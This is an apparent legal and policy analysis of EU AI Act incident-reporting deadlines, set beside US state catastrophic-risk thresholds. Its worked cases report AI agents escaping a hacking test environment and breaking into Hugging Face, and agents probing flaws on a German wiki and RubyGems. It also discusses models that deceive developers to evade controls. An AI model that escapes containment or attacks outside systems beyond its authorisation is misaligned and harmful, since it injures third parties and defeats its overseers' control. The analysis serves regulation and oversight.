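
| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
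| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the signatory has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks.

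The deadlines make more sense if they rank harms by how much a quick warning can achieve, not by severity, since a computer intrusion must be reported sooner than a death. A quick warning about an intrusion lets other companies look for the same attack in their own systems and change stolen passwords. After a death, the provider may need several days to find out whether the person used its model at all.

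Urgency explains only part of the order of the deadlines. A death must be reported sooner than a serious injury, although a fast response could still help the injured person, so here the drafters seem to have put the graver harm first. The word "irreversible" also fits badly with urgency, since authorities can do most about a disruption that they can still reverse. The order of the deadlines would make a poor severity scale.

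The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but these breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict, so a provider might argue that a breach that harmed nobody was not a serious incident. A signatory that relied on this argument would be ignoring a deadline it had accepted, which would weaken the Code's value as evidence of the signatory's compliance. A provider that had not signed the Code would have a stronger argument, and the AI Office would have to show that the breach led to one of the four harms.

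### Suspicion is enough

Signatories must report if they establish that their model caused the harm or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The Code does not define this phrase, but it must mean less than proof, because the root cause analysis is not due with the initial report and a signatory that lacks other information only has to record that it is missing. A provider misreads the rule if it waits for a coroner or a court before reporting, or if it does not report because the victim was already ill.

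Many thousands of people in the EU probably show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT each week. The provider must report such a case as a serious incident only if the person comes to serious harm and the provider has reason to suspect that the model contributed.

The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be much later than the harm. Suppose a man dies on 1 March, a newspaper links his death to an unnamed chatbot on 3 March, and the provider finds his conversations on 10 March. The report is due on 20 March. If the newspaper had named the chatbot, the provider would have found it hard to deny being aware on 3 March, and the report would have been due on 13 March.

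This rule gives providers a reason not to look for incidents, so the Code also requires signatories to search for them. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident. If a provider has never reported anything, a reviewer can ask which of these sources it checked and when.

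The suspicion standard applies only to the cause of the harm. The Code has no similar rule for doubt about how bad the harm is, such as whether a power company will ever recover its control system. Waiting to find out could take up the two days allowed for reporting. A provider can report in time and state that it does not yet know whether the disruption is irreversible. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code's recitals and the Commission both state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

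### A worked case: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with the usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the intrusion did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

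The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies, because the Code names cyberattacks as an example. Nobody died, so the deadline for deaths does not apply. The two-day deadline does not apply either, since Hugging Face contained the attack and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the datasets held personal data, the intrusion might also have breached rules protecting fundamental rights, which has a 15-day deadline. A provider whose incident fits two categories has to meet the earlier deadline.

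Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If OpenAI became aware that day, its report under the AI Act was due by 25 July. It named its models publicly on 21 July, so the deadline was 26 July at the latest.

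OpenAI seems to have met either date. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes a Commission spokesman confirming receipt of a notification on 23 July. Eight days later, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is not public whether OpenAI's notification contained everything the Code requires in an initial report.

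In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Anselm Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) excludes pre-release testing. Article 3(63) supports this view for the unreleased model, since it excludes models used for research or development before their release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the agents' escape fits that category poorly, even though they attacked a real company. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and nobody intended the agents to leave the test environment. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs updating to cover models still in testing.

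The better argument for a duty to report concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, according to DW, and testing a model already on sale is not "prior to" its release. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but the Code requires only that a covered model was involved, directly or indirectly. The argument holds only if Sol reached the EU market before the intrusion and the agents using it contributed to it.

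*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. The clearest gap would be an intrusion by an unreleased model acting alone. The intrusion could do the same damage to the same company, and the model's provider could cite both Article 2(8) and Article 3(63) as grounds for not reporting it.

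The Commission first praised its "good collaboration" with OpenAI. It later sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Constantin, who relays a Euronews report. OpenAI already had a duty to report in July, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

### Near misses and what reports change

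The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. Two other cases involving OpenAI show how hard it can be to tell a near miss from a serious incident.

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results and hints for later agents on a German wiki for software developers, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. The Commission's spokesman nevertheless confirmed on 7 September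 that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that it had not, but the spokesman's on-the-record statement is better evidence.

The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

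If the agents never got into RubyGems, the event was a near miss and OpenAI may have been entitled not to file. If they did get in, OpenAI may still have had to file even without a victim, because the Code's deadline applies to a serious breach whether or not anyone lost data. A provider that judges each event alone can also miss what the events have in common. In the wiki and Hugging Face cases, agents had used or attacked outside systems in ways their developer had not intended. A provider's incident reports must include patterns reasonably connected with the incident, including data on near misses.

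Near misses must also inform the next risk assessment, even when the provider does not report them. Under Measure 7.6, a provider may have to update its Model Report after a serious incident or near miss, whether it involved the provider's own model or "a similar model". A provider may therefore have to look again at its own models after a competitor's incident. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic apparently did this after the Hugging Face case, reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs and finding the three attacks that it disclosed in July.

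Incidents that look minor as systemic risks can also show that the provider's probability estimate is wrong. Suppose a provider has accepted a risk on the assumption that its chatbot contributes to about one death a year in the EU, and then learns of three in one month. If the deaths are independent and the estimate is right, the chance of three or more in a given month is about 1 in 11,000. The provider must report each death within ten days, and it has good reason to think its estimate was too low. Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess its whole safety and security framework if the deaths likely indicate that the risk is no longer acceptable.

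## Working with casualty and damage thresholds alongside the EU test

In the EU, a provider may have to report a single death connected with its model. California, New York and Illinois use the term "catastrophic risk" for possible harm that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models in both the EU and the US, so one team often has to satisfy both kinds of rule.

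### One definition in three states

California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of an advanced model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
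- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damaged or lost property is worth over $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

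Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would pass the threshold, but exactly 50 casualties would not. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

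Summaries of the California law often blur its wording. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a risk that using a model "could cause" the harm. The statute requires only a material contribution, so a developer that assessed only the harms its model would cause by itself would read the law too narrowly.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different term, "critical harm", and a higher threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state then replaced that text, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's definition almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

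| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Harm figure | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

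The New York dates come from Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

All three states apply their rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but falls outside the state laws. The heaviest state duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessment with each new model. California does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, although the company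 must follow its own framework. Under the Code, a signatory may not proceed while it considers a systemic risk unacceptable.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Skadden reports that President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that the RAISE Act could be a target.

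### Where the figure of 50 came from

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The final Act lists the legislature's reasons for regulating frontier AI but gives none for choosing 50. It requires a yearly review of its definitions of the models and companies it covers, but not of the casualty threshold.

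Another change may matter more than halving the number. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the earlier version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent, without human supervision, defrauds 100,000 people of $12,000 each over a year, for a total loss of $1.2 billion. Taking money by false pretences is one of the crimes the Act lists. The whole fraud would have counted as one scheme under the earlier wording, but the developer can now argue that it was 100,000 incidents of $12,000.

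### OpenAI's much higher figure

Companies also choose their own figures. A footnote to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards address many lesser harms.

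A scenario with 500 deaths would therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but not as a severe harm under OpenAI's framework. However, OpenAI's footnote does not require a single incident, so thousands of deaths spread over a year could reach its figure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is not only severe but also plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

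On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from the development, storage, use or deployment of OpenAI's most advanced models. Most of that wording comes from the American laws, not from Article 3(65).

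This definition is compatible with the EU's only because of the word "includes". Article 3(65) does not require severe harm, and it covers effects on fundamental rights even when nobody is injured. A company that treated "severe harm" as the whole of systemic risk would leave out most of those effects. If it also kept the 2025 figure of thousands of casualties, it would fall short of California's law.

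### What a number settles

A numeric threshold settles which outcomes matter before anyone has a stake in the answer. Under the Code, one signatory can describe 60 deaths as "moderate" while another describes the same 60 deaths as "critical". In California, two developers that expect 60 deaths from a scenario must both treat the harm as large enough to meet the threshold, so an outsider can compare their assessments on that point.

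Threat modellers can also work from the casualty threshold, asking how much toxin would injure 51 people, which steps an attacker would need to complete to make and release it, and which of those steps a model could help with. Testers can then measure how much the model helps with those steps. The threshold stays the same while the capability tiers derived from it change with the evidence.

Casualty and damage thresholds also make a company's public statements easier to check. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a company publishes that its model poses no such risk while its staff expect an attack to injure hundreds, a prosecutor can compare the statement with what the staff expected. A company has more room to defend a claim that a risk is not "significant."

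### Probability and causation

The states set no figure for probability. If two developers agreed that an attack would kill 200 people and that its yearly chance was 1 in 50,000, one could call the risk "material" and the other could disagree without either contradicting the text. OpenAI's framework has the same gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, quotes the framework's standard that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and objects that the level of assurance required is unclear.

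Causation is equally unsettled because the statutes do not define "materially contribute". Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of completing an attack without a model and a 15 percent chance with one. If the attack succeeds, the chance that it would have failed without the model is (15 − 10) ÷ 15, or one in three. A court would answer no if it asked whether the attack would probably have failed without the model, but it could answer yes if it asked whether the model's help was a substantial factor. The word "contribute" fits the second question better. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

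Assessors must also decide which deaths and losses to include. The statutes do not specify how long after an incident a death still counts, or whether a patient who dies because a hospital has lost power counts. A threshold looks most precise when deaths and losses are easy to count, as after an explosion, but after an attack on infrastructure the counting method can determine whether the threshold is met.

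### Four cases under both tests

In the scenario graded earlier, a model helps a small group release a pathogen that infects two million people. If even one in a thousand of them dies, the attack kills 2,000 people. It exceeds both the state threshold and OpenAI's, and it is among the risks that every signatory of the Code must assess.

The tests give different results for a smaller attack. If a group poisons 30 people with a toxin, the harm is below every numeric threshold, but a signatory still has to consider such scenarios because the Code's description of chemical and biological risks has no minimum number of victims. The assessor may grade the number of people harmed as "low" and the gravity as "high".

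The tests also use different baselines. The state laws exclude information that people can already find without a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks). If an older foundation model already gives the same help as a new one, but no other kind of source does, the risk still counts. In the EU, a provider that had not signed the Code could argue that the same risk is not "specific" to the most advanced models.

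Suppose a cyberattack cuts power to a region of five million people for two days. Six people die during the outage, and mortality statistics later show 60 more deaths than usual among the old and the ill. The attack and the outage destroy $200 million of equipment and stock. If each resident's lost output is worth $120 a day, the region loses another $1.2 billion.

| What the assessor counts | Deaths | Loss | Above the state figure? |
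|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths and damaged property | 6 | $200 million | No |
| All excess deaths and damaged property | 66 | $200 million | Yes, on deaths |
| Direct deaths, damaged property and lost output | 6 | $1.4 billion | Yes, on money |

The last row is the hardest to defend, because the statutes cover damage to or loss of "property", and lost output is not clearly property. OpenAI's framework refers to "economic damage", which would include lost output, but its threshold is at least 70 times the loss here.

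Whether a human oversaw the attack matters even more. If an AI agent carried out the attack without supervision, the state definition can apply. If criminals directed the model throughout, the conduct had meaningful human oversight, so the cyberattack clause does not apply, however many people died. A prosecutor could argue that a criminal who only typed in a target and left the agent to work did not meaningfully oversee it.

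The Code makes no such distinction, since cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure whoever directs them. If there was no attack and grid engineers followed a model's bad advice, the state definition does not apply. The provider would have to consider the risk in the Code's open search and decide whether it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

In the earlier recruitment example, a biased model handles two million applications from members of a minority and denies them about 20,000 interviews. If one in five of those interviews would have led to a job paying $40,000 a year, the group loses 4,000 jobs that would have paid $160 million a year in total, or $1.12 billion over seven years.

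This loss exceeds the monetary figure but still fails the state test for three reasons. Wages never earned are hardly lost property, the harm accumulates over many separate decisions, and the laws do not list rejecting an applicant as covered conduct. Lowering the threshold to $1 million would not make the laws apply. Under Article 3(65), the effect on fundamental rights is clearly relevant, and the dispute is over whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues count discrimination at scale among the risks that current EU laws leave out, so this case may fail the EU test too, for a different reason.

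**A slow loss of trust in elections.** Over six years, campaigns use AI models to spread false claims that officials rig the count, and the share of voters who trust the results falls from 70 to 50 percent. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so the case meets no numeric threshold. Even if a single riot after one election seriously injured 60 people, the models would have done none of the things on the states' list, because people directed them to write the false claims.

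The EU test covers this kind of harm, because harmful manipulation is on the Code's fixed list and Article 3(65) includes damage to society as a whole. But the assessor has to show how much of the loss of trust is due to AI. If trust fell by 15 points over the same years in similar countries without such campaigns, only five points of the 20-point fall are left to explain, and other national events may account for some of those. The evidence may therefore not support a high grade.

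| Case | State laws | OpenAI's 2025 figure | EU test | What separates the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen, 2 million infected | Met | Met | Met | Nothing at this size |
| Power failure, few direct deaths | Depends on the count and on who directed the attack | Not met | Met for an attack, uncertain for bad advice | "No meaningful human oversight" and "property" in the state laws |
| Discriminatory screening | Not met | Not met | Arguable | "Single incident" and the list of conduct in the state laws, "fundamental rights" in the EU test |
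| Loss of trust in elections | Not met | Not met | Covered, but severity is hard to prove | The list of conduct in the state laws, "society as a whole" in the EU test |

The size of the threshold determines only some of these results. In the power failure, the counting method and the list of conduct matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100, and in the last two cases its size makes no difference.

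### Is the EU test too vague?

Many of the scholars Hacker and colleagues review criticise the EU concept for leaving too much to whoever applies it. Griffin, writing about the Digital Services Act, argues that turning such broad concepts into concrete measures involves value judgements and power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Palumbo asks how much political discretion the EU laws delegate and to whom, and worries that they have a weaker democratic basis than financial regulation, where supervisors have fairly explicit mandates and indicators. Others warn of "risk theatre", in which the duties give an appearance of control although nobody has settled which risks count.

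The legislatures of California and New York make a related case for fixed rules. Both found companies' voluntary reports too inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure. They were addressing reporting as a whole, and neither explicitly defends the casualty figure. But a common figure is one way to make reports comparable, and the EU definition does not include one.

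The best reply is that a numeric threshold moves discretion without removing it. A company can't dispute the figure of 50, but it can still dispute how probable the harm is, whether the contribution is material and how to count indirect deaths. Griffin's point also applies to numeric rules, since someone had to decide that a death and a serious injury count equally and that a lost job doesn't count. But the California legislature made those choices in a public vote, whereas under the Code companies largely make them in documents that the public sees only in summary. Palumbo's worry about democratic grounding favours the numeric approach on this point.

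### Is a numeric threshold arbitrary, or too narrow?

Under a threshold of 50 deaths, 49 deaths and 51 deaths fall into different categories, though few people would say they differ in kind. The earlier figure of 100 suggests that the choice was partly a matter of negotiation. Defenders of numeric limits can answer that every legal limit has this fault and that the exact figure matters less when estimates are very uncertain.

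The exact casualty threshold matters little when the options are close together, but it matters when they differ as much as California's and OpenAI's do. Suppose an assessor expects a successful toxin attack to injure or kill between 5 and 5,000 people and thinks each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. The chance of more than 50 casualties is then about 67 percent, and the chance of more than 100 is about 57 percent. The chance of more than 2,000, which is closer to OpenAI's figure, is only about 13 percent.

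The more serious objection is that the casualty threshold leaves out some harms. In the earlier example, the 9,000 deaths a year from a chatbot's bad medical advice would not count under the state laws, because there would be no single incident and no listed conduct. Hacker and colleagues' proposed criteria would include such a case, since they do not require a single event.

Companies can defend a high bar on practical grounds, as OpenAI does, because a company that treats every harm as catastrophic may spend too little on the few that could kill thousands. American legislators can also point to laws that address other harms. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern matters such as bias and discrimination, and the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. The Code's drafters similarly relied on other EU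 laws to defend their short list, but CDT found gaps in those laws.

A casualty or damage threshold is therefore a more convincing reason to include a scenario than to exclude one. If a credible scenario would kill more than 50 people, a provider would find it very hard to explain to the AI Office why the harm was not severe. But a scenario below the threshold may still involve the kinds of effect that Article 3(65) names, and a provider cannot exclude it by citing California's law.

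### One assessment for both tests

A company can avoid doing the work twice by using one set of scenarios for both. The Code already requires scenarios for each systemic risk, and a few extra facts make them usable under the state laws. Each scenario should record:

- whether the harm comes from one event or accumulates over time;
- whether the model advises people, acts under their direction or acts alone;
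- whether people could get the same information without an AI model, and separately whether weaker models already provide it;
- which losses are injuries, damaged property, lost income or falls in share prices.

The assessors then grade every scenario on the five severity dimensions described earlier. They do this before estimating casualties or costs in detail, so that a large or small figure doesn't influence the grades for harms that nobody can count.

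The company next applies the numeric test to scenarios with countable losses. A range of estimated losses is more useful than a single estimate because it shows how likely the harm is to pass each threshold. If the yearly chance of the toxin attack is 1 in 1,000 and 67 percent of successful attacks would injure or kill more than 50 people, the yearly chance of passing the state threshold is about 6.7 in 10,000. The yearly chance of more than 2,000 casualties is about 1.3 in 10,000. The company still has to decide whether 6.7 in 10,000 is "material" in California and acceptable under the Code, but it can no longer use a lower probability for one regulator than for another.

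Assessors can calculate the result with and without indirect deaths and lost output, as in the power failure. If only one of the results crosses the threshold, it is safer to treat the scenario as catastrophic under state law. The company might then assess and disclose a risk unnecessarily, but wrongly excluding the scenario could make its public statement misleading.

Finally, they record the two results side by side. A scenario that fails the numeric test keeps its EU grade, and one that passes does not automatically rank above a scenario that has no number. The biological attack would pass both tests. The entry for hiring would read "not a catastrophic risk under state law; high for the number of people affected; specificity disputed".

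Incident reporting needs its own list, because the threshold of 50 casualties mostly no longer applies once harm has occurred. Under the state laws, a single death or bodily injury is a "critical safety incident" if it results from loss of control over a model or from the theft of its weights. If a suicide were linked to a chatbot, the provider would have to report it in the EU within ten days if it reasonably suspected that its model contributed, but in California probably only if the chatbot's behaviour amounted to loss of control.

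The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so in the United States it could qualify only under a clause on models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk materially increased. The EU's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applies without proof of either.

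### What the combined procedure costs and where it fails

Most of the extra assessments come from the EU test. If a company has 20 scenarios and two assessors grade each on five dimensions, they produce 200 grades. If eight of those scenarios have countable losses and both assessors independently estimate casualties and property damage, they add only 32 figures. Each figure can take more work, though, because it may require an epidemiologist or an energy economist, while an assessor can assign a grade from a written anchor in minutes.

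Using both tests also creates a legal risk. The AI Office receives a detailed Model Report, while the American states require a public summary. A company could truthfully publish that its model poses no catastrophic risk and tell the AI Office that discrimination is a serious systemic risk. That could look like concealment to a reader who saw only the public summary. The summary should explain that "catastrophic risk" is a term of state law and does not cover every serious harm.

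Numeric thresholds may also draw money away from harms that are hard to quantify. Managers can compare two casualty estimates more easily than two paragraphs about public trust, so they may spend more of the safety budget on harms with estimates. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the safeguards for scenarios that have numbers with those for scenarios that have equally high grades but no numbers. If the company has paid for new controls only in the first group, it is using the numeric test to decide its safety spending, which the test was not meant to do.

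Some harm may escape both tests. Hacker and colleagues describe how several models can fail in a synchronised way, for example because their developers trained them on similar data. The state wording handles part of this problem, since a developer whose model materially contributes to a $1.5 billion loss must consider the whole loss, not only its own share. But no company can test how its agents will interact with a rival's unreleased ones, and the Code asks each signatory to judge only its own models. An authority with access to several companies' assessments could compare their scenarios, which is one more reason for companies to describe them in the same terms.
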